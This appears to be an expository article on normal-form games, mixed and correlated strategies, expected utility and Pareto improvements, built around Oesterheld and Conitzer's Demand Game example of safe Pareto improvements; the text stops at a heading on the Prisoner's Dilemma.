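# Normal-form games, strategies and payoffs in the analysis of safe Pareto improvements

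## The problem and the payoff table

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a strategic interaction that leaves everyone involved at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the original interaction would have turned out. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. Economists call a change that makes nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, and this kind is "safe" because the parties can be sure of that without estimating how likely anything is. Such a change is most useful in conflicts where the parties can see that disaster is possible but cannot agree on, or even guess, what would happen if they went ahead.

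In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduce the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Neither wanted the desert between them until geologists found oil there, and now both would like to annex it. Each country can demand the desert and send an army to take it (DM, "demand with military"), give up the desert but raise an army to defend its existing territory (RM, "refrain with military"), send only its leader to make the demand (DL), or make no demand and raise no army (RL). If both send armies to take the desert, they fight a devastating war, but no war follows if both send only their leaders. If only one country is armed, it will notice that the other is unarmed and invade.

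| Aliceland (rows) / Bobbesia (columns) | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (army, demand) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RM** (army, no demand) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (no army, demand) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (no army, no demand) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is the Demand Game. Aliceland chooses a row, Bobbesia chooses a column, and the cell where they meet shows Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second. If Aliceland plays DM and Bobbesia plays RM, Aliceland gets the desert without a fight and receives a payoff of 2, while Bobbesia gets 0. If both play DM, they go to war and each gets −3. A country does even worse if it has no army and its neighbour has one, getting −5 while the neighbour gets 5.

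A normal-form game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An action, which textbooks also call a pure strategy, is an option a player can choose. An outcome is one action for each player and corresponds to one cell of the table. The game is usually written (A, u), where A = A₁ × A₂ is the set of all outcomes and A₁ and A₂ are the two countries' action sets. Both action sets are {DM, RM, DL, RL}, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes. The payoff function u assigns to each outcome a payoff profile, a list with one number for each player. For example, u(DM, RM) = (2, 0), which means that u₁(DM, RM) = 2 and u₂(DM, RM) = 0. With n players, A = A₁ × … × Aₙ and u returns n numbers.

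Different outcomes can have the same payoff profile. The Demand Game has sixteen outcomes but only six payoff profiles. The four cells at the top left, where both countries are armed, have the same payoffs as the corresponding four at the bottom right, where neither is, with one exception. Two armed demands give −3 to each country, while two unarmed demands give 1 to each. The change that Oesterheld and Conitzer propose uses this difference.

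### Two equilibria

How would two sensible countries play? Game theorists usually start from the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could get more by changing only their own action. To put it in symbols, write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. An outcome a is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other action aᵢ′ open to that player,

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ).

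At (DM, RM), Aliceland gets 2. It would get 1 by switching to RM and −5 by switching to DL or RL. Bobbesia gets 0, and would get −3 by switching to DM and −5 by disarming. Neither country gains by switching, so (DM, RM) is an equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so (RM, DM) is one too.

No other cell passes. At (DM, DM) either country could switch to RM and get 0 in place of −3. At (RM, RM) either could switch to DM and get 2 in place of 1. And wherever a country is unarmed, it gains by arming: at (DL, DL), for instance, a country that switches to DM goes from 1 to 5. (There is a third equilibrium if the countries may randomise.)

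Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise (recalled in Brandl and Brandt, 2023, *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*). The Demand Game has more than one, which creates an equilibrium selection problem. Nothing in the definition of equilibrium favours (DM, RM) over (RM, DM), and Aliceland and Bobbesia have opposite preferences between them. If each expects the other to give way, both play DM, the best reply to that expectation, and the result is war. If each expects the other to demand, both play RM and neither gets the desert. Both countries can therefore reason correctly and still end up in any of the four armed cells, including the two that are not equilibria.

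### Could a better theory choose?

Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) proved in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that any theory that picks out a single equilibrium in every game must violate at least one of three conditions that look harmless. A theory here is a rule that takes a game and returns the strategies it recommends to the players. Non-emptiness requires the rule to always recommend something. One-person rationality requires that, in a game with one player, it recommend only choices that maximise that player's payoff. Consistency requires that, when some players have committed to their recommended strategies, the rule still recommend the same strategies to the others in the smaller game that remains.

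Rationality and consistency are enough to restrict the rule to Nash equilibria. If every player but one carries out the recommendation, the remaining player faces a one-player game in which the recommended strategy must be optimal, as the definition of equilibrium requires. The harder half of the result is that a rule satisfying all three conditions cannot leave out any equilibrium. This holds for the classes of games that Norde and colleagues studied, one of which contains all finite games with randomised strategies.

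Their consistency condition compares games with different numbers of players, and as Brandl and Brandt note, the result has no implications if the number of players stays fixed. It may therefore be of little interest to someone who cares only about disputes between two countries. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, avoids this limitation by keeping the players the same and varying only their actions. The Demand Game is small enough to work through the argument. Crescenzi's axiom of joint dominance requires a rule to recommend any outcome in which each player's action is best whatever the others do. Merging consistency requires that if a rule recommends the same outcome in two smaller games, it also recommends that outcome in the game formed by pooling the two games' actions.

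A rule that selects (DM, RM) cannot drop (RM, DM). If Bobbesia can only play DM while Aliceland keeps all four actions, Aliceland's best action is RM, with a payoff of 0, so joint dominance requires the rule to select (RM, DM) in this smaller game. If instead Aliceland can only play RM while Bobbesia keeps all four actions, Bobbesia's best action is DM, with a payoff of 2, so the rule must again select (RM, DM). Pooling the actions of these two smaller games gives the whole Demand Game, so merging consistency requires the rule to select (RM, DM) there as well.

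Selection is still possible. A defender of selection has some reason to reject merging consistency, because we can infer little about what Aliceland should do when Bobbesia has yet to decide from the fact that Aliceland should give way when Bobbesia is certain to demand the desert. The theorems show what must be given up to keep selection, and people can disagree about whether that is too much. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) goes further and calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", but no theorem establishes that judgement.

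Symmetry might help select an equilibrium in this game, but not in general, because the parties to a dispute usually differ. The two countries here are in identical positions, so perhaps one should expect them to do the same thing, which they do only in the randomised equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that they made the game symmetric only for simplicity.

### What the normal form leaves out

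The pair (A, u) contains very little about the dispute. It has no order of moves, and each country chooses once without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that Aliceland moves first and Bobbesia sees it send its army. Bobbesia would then get −3 from DM, 0 from RM and −5 from staying unarmed, so it refrains and Aliceland gets the desert. The payoffs are the same as before, but there is no longer a selection problem. One can still write this game as a table by treating each of Bobbesia's complete plans ("if they do this, we do that") as one action. But Bobbesia has four possible answers to each of Aliceland's four moves, so its four columns become 256.

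The names of the actions are also irrelevant in the theory, so replacing DM with X and RM with Y throughout leaves the game the same. People, however, often rely on names and context. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about focal points, outcomes that stand out to everyone for reasons other than the payoffs. An old map that shows the desert in Aliceland's colours could lead both governments to expect (DM, RM), even if the map has no legal force and changes no number in the table. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that context can matter. They reply that where it does, it should be added as further information alongside (A, u), and they assume that their games have no context relevant to the decision. This assumption is not trivial, since their argument compares a game about sending armies with a game about sending leaders.

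Game theorists begin with the normal form partly because it contains so little. Whatever follows from (A, u) alone holds for every dispute with those payoffs, whether it concerns oil or anything else. A safe Pareto improvement also involves comparing two games, which is far easier when each is a table. The normal form omits the order of moves, but that doesn't matter in this story because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that whoever plays the Demand Game does so simultaneously and cannot make further commitments during play.

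### What the two countries want

In Aliceland and Bobbesia, parliament appoints a commission to choose the country's actions on its behalf. Alice leads Aliceland's commission and Bob leads Bobbesia's. Each parliament trusts its commission's judgement more than its own, so the obvious instruction is to make whatever demands the commission thinks best for the country, perhaps with a reward that rises with the country's payoff. The default is the play that results from this instruction. The parliaments cannot predict how it will go, and it may end in war. They can instead give other instructions, publicly and bindingly, and each parliament can make its instructions depend on what the other parliament does.

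In some games, the players can simply agree on a peaceful outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Nearly everyone expects mutual betrayal, so a binding deal to cooperate is better for both players than the default. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could avoid war by agreeing to toss a coin between (DM, RM) and (RM, DM), which gives each country 1 on average. But Aliceland will refuse if it expects Alice to win the desert and bring home 2. If both countries expect to win 2, no deal can satisfy them both, because the payoffs in each cell add up to at most 2.

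*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same problem in Chicken, which has the same structure as the armed part of the Demand Game. It may be very unclear what the players would do by default, and they may hold conflicting beliefs about it. They may also misreport their beliefs, since a player who claims to be certain of winning can hold out for better terms. Misreporting is a problem for any scheme in which the parties pool their forecasts and then bargain from them.

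The parliaments therefore look for a change they can make without having to predict what Alice and Bob would do. Whatever the two would have done by default, each country should get at least as much as it would have got then, and both should get more if the default would have been war. A later section defines this formally.

### The proposed change

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal has two parts. Both parliaments tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, so that neither country raises an army. They also tell them to treat (DL, DL), the clash of two leaders, as if it were worth −3 to each side, the payoff of war. Alice and Bob then face this game:

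| Alice (rows) / Bob (columns) | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act on these payoffs, for instance because the parliaments pay them accordingly. The countries still value every outcome as in the Demand Game, so a clash of leaders is worth 1 to each country.

Disarmament alone would rule out war, but without the artificial −3 it could leave a country worse off. If Alice and Bob were unarmed and acted on the true payoffs, DL would give Alice 1 against Bob's DL, where RL would give her 0, and 2 against his RL, where RL would give her 1. She would always demand, so would he, and each country would get 1. If the default would have been (DM, RM), Aliceland would have got 2, so disarmament would have left it 1 worse off. The −3 makes demanding as risky for the commissions as it was with armies, so they face the same hard choice as before.

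The table for Alice and Bob is now the same as the armed corner of the Demand Game, except that DL replaces DM and RL replaces RM. If they play it the way they would have played the original, then wherever they would have gone to war they now have a clash of leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, both countries get what they would have got in the original. This result depends on the assumption that they play the two games the same way, and so far the only reason to believe it is that the tables look alike.

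Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on a matching one from the other. Otherwise, if Bobbesia disarmed, Aliceland could send its army and get a payoff of 5.

### Where the idea came from

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Oesterheld proposed an early version of safe Pareto improvements in unpublished work there in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered something similar. In 2017 Baumann named the early version "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is a person who fears death threats and so acquires a second, pointless goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The hope was that a blackmailer would then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would die if the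 threat were carried out. Baumann thought this more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who can hardly change what they care about. The clash of leaders in the Demand Game plays the same role as the sphere, because it is a harmless event that the commissions treat as a disaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer later developed the more general idea of safe Pareto improvements, which they presented in 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and published in full in a journal in 2022.

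## Strategies and payoff numbers

The Demand Game has two equilibria in which one country demands the desert and the other gives way, and a third in which both countries randomize their choices. Finding the third requires averaging payoffs over the possible outcomes, and it is not obvious that averaging numbers such as 2 for a desert full of oil and −3 for a war is justified. The parliaments' idea of tossing a coin for the desert, which gives each country 1 on average, also depends on averaging payoffs.

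### Mixed strategies

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's own actions. Aliceland might play DM with probability 1/4 and RM with probability 3/4 by drawing a card and sending its army into the desert only if it is a spade. *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (Aumann, 1974) describes this as selecting a pure strategy with a random device, usually something like a coin or a roulette wheel. A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action.

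Write σᵢ for player i's mixed strategy and σᵢ(aᵢ) for the probability it gives to action aᵢ. The players draw independently, so Aliceland's card carries no information about Bobbesia's. The probability of an outcome is therefore the product of the probabilities of the actions in it, and player i's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs weighted by those products:

Uᵢ(σ) = Σ σ₁(a₁) × σ₂(a₂) × … × σₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a), summed over all outcomes a in A.

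*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) builds its theory on the fact that this formula is linear in each player's probabilities taken separately. If Bobbesia's strategy stays fixed, Aliceland's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from its individual actions, weighted by the probabilities it gives them. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a mixed strategy never does better than the best action it includes, and it does equally well only if all the actions it includes tie for best. A list of mixed strategies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies.

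### The third equilibrium

In the Demand Game we can set DL and RL aside, because DM pays a country more than either of them whatever the other country does, and no equilibrium includes an action of that kind. This leaves the armed corner of the table:

| Aliceland (rows) / Bobbesia (columns) | DM | RM |
|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Bobbesia plays DM with probability q. Aliceland's expected payoffs are then

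- from DM: −3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q
- from RM: 0q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − q

For Aliceland, DM is better if q is below 1/4 and RM is better if q is above it. Aliceland is therefore willing to mix only at q = 1/4, where the two actions tie. The game is symmetric, so Bobbesia is willing to mix only if Aliceland also demands with probability 1/4. Both actions then give each country an expected payoff of 3/4.

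War breaks out with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Each country gets the desert unopposed with probability 3/16, and neither demands it with probability 9/16. The coin toss would have given each country 1. The whole difference of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 comes from the risk of war, which leaves a country 4 below that level.

Aliceland's probability of 1/4 comes from Bobbesia's payoffs, because it is the probability that makes Bobbesia indifferent between DM and RM. Suppose that war becomes worse for Bobbesia alone, with a payoff of −4. If Aliceland demands with probability p, Bobbesia expects 2 − 6p from DM and 1 − p from RM, which are equal at p = 1/5. Bobbesia therefore demands as often as before, even though it has more to fear from war, while Aliceland demands less often. Bobbesia's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) give a similar example in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*,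 where a soldier on night guard may fall asleep and an officer may inspect. If the army punishes sleeping more harshly, the soldier sleeps just as often in equilibrium, and the officer inspects less. Whether anybody behaves like this depends on what a mixed strategy is supposed to describe.

### What a mixed strategy describes

Taken literally, a mixed strategy describes a player who actually draws a card. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* reports that *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded the field, took the purpose to be concealment, since an opponent cannot exploit a choice that nobody could have predicted. That makes sense in a game like Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. But a player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to carry out the draw. If Bobbesia demands with probability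 1/4, Aliceland gets 3/4 from DM, from RM and from any mixture of the two. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who do randomise usually want to influence somebody. A tax authority that audits at random cares about the audit rate and wants taxpayers to know it. In the Demand Game, secrecy can even be harmful, because a country that has decided to send its army would like the other to find out and give way.

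Perhaps nobody randomises, and the 1/4 is Bobbesia's degree of confidence that Aliceland will demand the desert. This suits the story of the two parliaments, which cannot predict what Alice and Bob will do. But an equilibrium of beliefs predicts very little about actions. DM and RM are both best replies to a belief of 1/4, so all four armed outcomes, including war, are compatible with the equilibrium. It is also unclear why both sides would hold exactly these beliefs. In a later paper, Aumann says that the usual justification will strike many people as circular, since each player has reason to play their part only if they believe that the other will.

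The probabilities can also be interpreted as frequencies in a population. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, imagines a large population for each role, with one person drawn at random from each whenever the game is played. If a quarter of each population always demands and the rest always refrain, both groups do equally well, so nobody has a reason to change. Battigalli (2026), in *Mixed Equilibrium*, also treats mixed actions as statistical distributions in populations instead of deliberate randomisation. This interpretation doesn't fit the game between Aliceland and Bobbesia over the desert, because neither country is drawn from a population.

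Even a population of players may not settle at the equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein report results for a game where player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both choose A, wins 1 if both choose B, and wins nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Of the 2,049 people who played as player 1, 65% chose A, about twice the predicted share. Of the 1,780 who played as player 2, 82% chose B, compared with a predicted 67%. One could reply that a steady state forms only with experience, which these people may have lacked.

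None of these accounts fits every use of the concept, and Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues more generally that the usual interpretation of a "strategy" is inconsistent with how game theorists apply the term. The account based on uncertainty is the most natural for the two parliaments, but they can be unsure what their commissions will do and still have no view on whether the chance of a demand is 1/4 or any other number. A later section explains how uncertain play of this kind enters the definition of a safe Pareto improvement.

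### Why payoffs can be averaged

Suppose we know only how Aliceland ranks the four armed outcomes. From best to worst, they are getting the desert unopposed, neither country demanding it, yielding it, and war. The payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −3 represent this ranking, but so do 100, 3, 2 and 1. The two sets have quite different averages, so an average means nothing until we have some reason to prefer one set. Osborne points out that knowing a person prefers a to b and b to c doesn't tell us whether they would choose b for certain or an even chance of a or c.

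John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, solved this problem by asking about the gambles directly. In their example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that has equal chances of holding tea or milk. If they take the coffee, then coffee is in a sense closer to tea than to milk on their scale. We can find exactly where it lies by varying the chances. If the best outcome is assigned the number 1 and the worst 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome at which the person would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and gambling between the best and the worst.

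We can read Aliceland's payoffs the same way. The 0 for yielding the desert means that Aliceland finds yielding as good as a gamble with a 3/5 chance of the desert and a 2/5 chance of war, because 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × (−3) = 0. The 1 for neither country demanding the desert means that Aliceland finds this outcome as good as a 4/5 chance of the desert and a 1/5 chance of war. A government that would rather yield than run a 40% risk of war for the desert would have different payoffs.

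This works only if a person's preferences are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern list the conditions as axioms. Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. If they prefer x to y and y to z, they prefer x to z. If x is better than y, a gamble between the two is better than y and worse than x. A small enough chance of something, however good or bad, makes only a small difference. Finally, the order in which one lists the parts of a gamble doesn't matter, and neither does the number of stages, as long as the overall probabilities are the same.

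The condition about small chances is a strong assumption when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. It implies that Aliceland would accept a small enough risk of war for a chance at the desert, rather than settle for the certainty that neither side demands it. A government that refuses every such risk violates the axiom, and no finite number can represent war in its table. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had more doubts about the axiom that people can compare any two prospects. They thought that whether individuals and organisations can always do so was an open question of fact, and noted that without this axiom utility would become a list of several numbers.

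If the axioms hold, one can attach a number v to every prospect so that better prospects get higher numbers and the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its parts:

v(x with probability α, otherwise y) = αv(x) + (1 − α)v(y).

Payoffs can be averaged because of how the utility scale is constructed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledge that they have practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Averaging therefore accounts for any caution Aliceland has about risk, because the payoffs already reflect it. In Osborne's example, a person's payoffs for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0. This person would take b for certain over any gamble between a and c in which the chance of a is below 9/10, even if b is worth much less money than a.

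### How far the numbers are fixed

The scale is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Let v and v′ be two scales that both satisfy the averaging rule for the same person, and let B and W be the best and worst outcomes. Any outcome x is as good as some gamble that gives B with probability α and W otherwise. The size of α depends only on the person's preferences, so it is the same on both scales:

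v(x) = v(W) + α(v(B) − v(W)) and v′(x) = v′(W) + α(v′(B) − v′(W)).

Eliminating α gives v′(x) = λv(x) + c, where λ = (v′(B) − v′(W)) / (v(B) − v(W)) is positive and c = v′(W) − λv(W) is a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare utility to temperature as physicists measured it before they had an absolute zero.

This matters for how the parliaments pay their commissions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a reward proportional to the utility of the outcome. A reward that only rises with utility would not be enough, even if Alice cares only about her average pay. If Aliceland's parliament pays her 0 for war, 3 for yielding, 4 if neither side demands the desert and 5 for getting it, it has added 3 to each of the country's payoffs, and she will demand the desert if she thinks the chance that Bob demands it is below 1/4. If it pays her 0, 1,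 2 and 20 instead, the ranking is the same, but she will demand the desert if she thinks that chance is below 18/19, so she will take risks that the country would not.

### Do people's preferences fit the scale?

People often do not choose between gambles as if they were maximizing an expected payoff. Osborne describes two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, you can have $2 million for certain, or a gamble that gives $10 million with probability 0.1, $2 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, you can have a gamble that gives $2 million with probability 0.11 or one that gives $10 million with probability 0.1, and each otherwise gives nothing. Many people choose the certain $2 million in the first case and the gamble on $10 million in the second.

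No scale of the kind described above allows this. Both options in the first choice include a 0.89 chance of $2 million. Replacing that shared part with a 0.89 chance of nothing gives exactly the other choice. Under the averaging rule, a part that two options share adds the same amount to both, so replacing it cannot reverse a preference. This principle is called the independence axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern do not list it separately, but their notation includes it, because they treat equally good prospects as the same object, so one can replace the other inside any gamble.

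The evidence is limited because nobody has paid experimental subjects these sums, and Osborne reports that people make few such choices when the stakes are small enough for a research budget. Random slips do not explain the pattern well, though, since the opposite combination of choices is much rarer. Most game theorists still assume the averaging rule, so it matters which conclusions about the Demand Game depend on that rule.

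### Rankings, scales and other people

A ranking of outcomes is enough for any claim that compares one sure outcome with another. To check that (DM, RM) is an equilibrium among pure strategies, one only has to compare single cells of each country's own payoffs. The same is true of the claims that DM is better than DL whatever the other country does and that a clash of leaders is better for both countries than a war. All three claims would still hold if one replaced Bobbesia's payoffs with any other numbers in the same order.

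The mixed equilibrium depends on more than how each player ranks the outcomes. When Bobbesia's payoff from war went from −3 to −4 above, its ranking stayed the same, even in the full table, where −5 was still the worst result. Yet Aliceland's probability of demanding fell from 1/4 to 1/5. Any comparison of expected payoffs, such as the claim that a mixture of two actions is better than a third, depends on the relative sizes of the differences between payoffs, but not on their unit or zero point. If we double all of Bobbesia's payoffs and add 7, both sides of the equation for Aliceland's probability change in the same way, and the answer is still 1/4. A later section relies on this freedom to rescale payoffs when it develops the idea that two tables can represent the same strategic problem.

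Neither a ranking nor a scale lets us compare one country's payoffs with the other's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that they consider only one person's utilities at a time, and Nash calls it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable. A payoff of 2 for each country does not mean that both are equally happy, since we could multiply all of Bobbesia's payoffs by 10 without changing its preferences. We can still say that one outcome is better for everyone, because this compares each country only with itself. To say that an outcome is fair, or that it produces the greatest total benefit, we need a further assumption about how to weigh the two countries.

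We can still add payoffs for other purposes, such as showing that no deal over the desert can give both countries 2. This argument is only about which pairs of payoffs are possible, so it doesn't require valuing the two countries' gains equally. If we multiplied Bobbesia's payoffs by 10, the same argument would work by adding Aliceland's payoff to a tenth of Bobbesia's.

### Sharing a random draw

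Mixed strategies assume that players randomise independently. Osborne and Rubinstein question this when discussing another interpretation of randomised play, in which a player's choice depends on something private and unrelated to the payoffs, such as a mood or what a manager ate for breakfast. They ask why such signals should be independent, since two players might read the same newspaper.

A correlated strategy profile is a probability distribution p over outcomes, and player i's expected payoff is the sum of p(a)uᵢ(a) over all outcomes a. The players can implement the profile with a shared device that draws an outcome from p and tells each of them their own action. Independent mixed strategies also produce a distribution over outcomes, in which the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the players' actions, but most distributions don't have this form. For example,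 the parliaments' coin toss puts probability 1/2 on (DM, RM) and 1/2 on (RM, DM), so each country demands half the time and they never fight. If each parliament tossed its own coin to choose between DM and RM, the countries would go to war a quarter of the time.

The players also have to agree on the probabilities. Aumann treats this as a separate issue from correlation, and Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, recall that his examples of devices whose probabilities people may disagree about include horse races and elections. Suppose the two countries let a race between two horses decide who gets the desert, and each is 90% sure that its own horse will win. Each expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for a total of 3.6, although a lottery with agreed probabilities could give them at most 2 in total. From here on, a correlated strategy profile is one whose probabilities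 all players accept.

### Two sets of feasible payoffs

The players can reach some payoff profiles by drawing together that they cannot reach by drawing separately. The standard illustration is a game about two people who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
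| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If they toss a coin and both go where it sends them, each gets 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2. Now suppose that they choose separately, player 1 going to Bach with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

U₁ = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and U₂ = pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q).

These are equal when pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1. Each player then gets 3p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 3/4 at p = 1/2. This best equal payoff from independent mixing is half the coin's payoff, because the players fail to coordinate half the time.

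The word "equal" here compares two people's payoffs, which is not meaningful on this scale, but the comparison only helps to pick out a point, and the underlying result does not depend on it. U₁ and U₂ add up to 3 times the probability that the players meet. For both to get at least 3/2, they would have to meet with certainty. Players who choose separately can only be certain to meet if both always go to the same concert, and then one of them gets 1. So no independent strategies give both players at least as much as the coin does.

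Independent mixing gives the players even less in equilibrium. Osborne finds that player 1 goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3, so each has an expected payoff of 2/3. The strategies that produced 3/4 are not an equilibrium, because player 1 could get an expected payoff of 1 by always going to Bach when player 2 goes there half the time. A payoff profile is feasible if the players have strategies that produce it, whether or not those strategies are an equilibrium.

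Oesterheld and Conitzer write C(Γ) for the set of payoff profiles that the players of a game Γ = (A, u) can reach with correlated strategy profiles. This set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two lotteries over outcomes have payoff profiles y and y′, then using the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t is also a lottery over outcomes, with payoff profile ty + (1 − t)y′. C(Γ) therefore consists of the payoff profiles in the table and all their weighted averages. In the concert game it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

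The same argument fails for independent strategies, because each player has to average separately. For example, averaging the strategies in which both always go to Bach with those in which both always go to Stravinsky makes each player choose Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability. This produces (2, 1) a quarter of the time and (1, 2) a quarter of the time, but half the time the players go to different places, which never happens under either original pair of strategies. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities separately but not in both together, because the probability of each outcome is the product of the two players' probabilities. The independent set contains (2, 1) and (1, 2) but not the point halfway between them.

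Sometimes the independent set is convex all the same, and the armed part of the Demand Game is an example. If Aliceland demands with probability p and Bobbesia with probability q, their expected payoffs are

U₁ = 1 + p − q − 4pq and U₂ = 1 − p + q − 4pq.

The difference between the payoffs is 2(p − q) and their sum is 2 − 8pq. If p exceeds q by d, then pq can take any value from 0, when q = 0, to 1 − d, when p = 1, so the sum can take any value from −6 + 8d to 2. For the same difference, the points in the triangle with corners (−3, −3), (2, 0) and (0, 2) have exactly these sums. The case in which q is larger works the same way. That triangle is also C(Γ), so the two countries can reach separately every payoff profile that they could reach with a shared coin. For example, each gets 1, the result of the coin toss, if both refrain.

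### When the players would follow the draw

In the Demand Game, the coin gives both countries a reason to comply. If both plan to refrain, either can gain by demanding instead and getting 2. But if a coin has chosen (DM, RM), neither gains by departing from it, because that outcome is already an equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a correlated strategy profile in which each player, knowing only their own instruction, does best to follow it if the others follow theirs.

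Such a profile need not be a lottery over ordinary equilibria. Osborne and Rubinstein use this game:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game's pure-strategy equilibria are (T, R) and (B, L), and in its mixed equilibrium each player gets 14/3 on average. Suppose a device chooses (T, L), (T, R) or (B, L) with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only their own action. If player 1 is told B, player 2 must have been told L, so B is best. If player 1 is told T, player 2 is equally likely to have been told L or R, so T gives 4 on average and B only 3.5. Player 1 therefore obeys, and by symmetry so does player 2. Each gets 5 on average, whereas no lottery over the three equilibria can give both players more than 14/3. Each player's action must be kept secret from the other, because if player 1 knew that the device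 had chosen (T, L), they would switch to B.

Forges and Ray report that in experiments where a mediator recommends actions, the vast majority of players follow the recommendations, although it is hard to tell why. Aliceland and Bobbesia do not have to rely on voluntary compliance, since their parliaments can bind the commissions to follow a draw. Binding instructions let them reach every payoff profile in C(Γ), including those that no equilibrium produces.

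## When one outcome is better for everyone

Binding instructions make many payoff profiles achievable, and Aliceland and Bobbesia disagree about how to rank most of them. For example, Aliceland prefers (2, 0) to (1, 1), while Bobbesia prefers (1, 1). But both prefer a clash of leaders to a war. The Pareto criterion, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, relies only on comparisons that no player disputes.

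A payoff profile y is a Pareto improvement on y′ if yᵢ ≥ yᵢ′ for every player i. It is a strict Pareto improvement if also yᵢ > yᵢ′ for at least one player. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if its payoff profile is a Pareto improvement on the other's. In the Demand Game, (DL, DL) has payoffs (1, 1) and is a strict Pareto improvement on (DM, DM), which has payoffs (−3, −3). The outcomes (DL, RL) and (DM, RM) both have payoffs (2, 0), so (DL, RL) is a Pareto improvement on (DM, RM) but not a strict one.

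Authors differ on whether an outcome that leaves every payoff unchanged counts as a Pareto improvement. When Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, they counted it, noting that this goes against convention. In their 2025 paper on choosing between games, they call an outcome "Pareto-better" only if some player gains. The main definition in the economist Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), requires that everyone gain, and a footnote gives the version in which one person gains and nobody loses. From here on, a Pareto improvement may leave every payoff unchanged (we can call it "weak" where that matters), and "strict" means that somebody gains. This suits the parliaments' proposal, which raises the countries' payoffs only where the default would have been war. Under a definition that required a gain, every other case would count as a failure.

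The relation is a partial order on payoff profiles. Every profile is a Pareto improvement on itself. If y improves on y′ and y′ improves on y″, then y improves on y″. Two different profiles cannot each be a Pareto improvement on the other. The order is partial because it leaves many pairs unranked. The Demand Game has six payoff profiles, which make fifteen pairs, and the relation ranks only three of them, because (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are each better for both countries than war. It does not rank war against (5, −5), because the unarmed country gets −5 if it is invaded but −3 in a war.

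### The Prisoner's Dilemma, pair by pair

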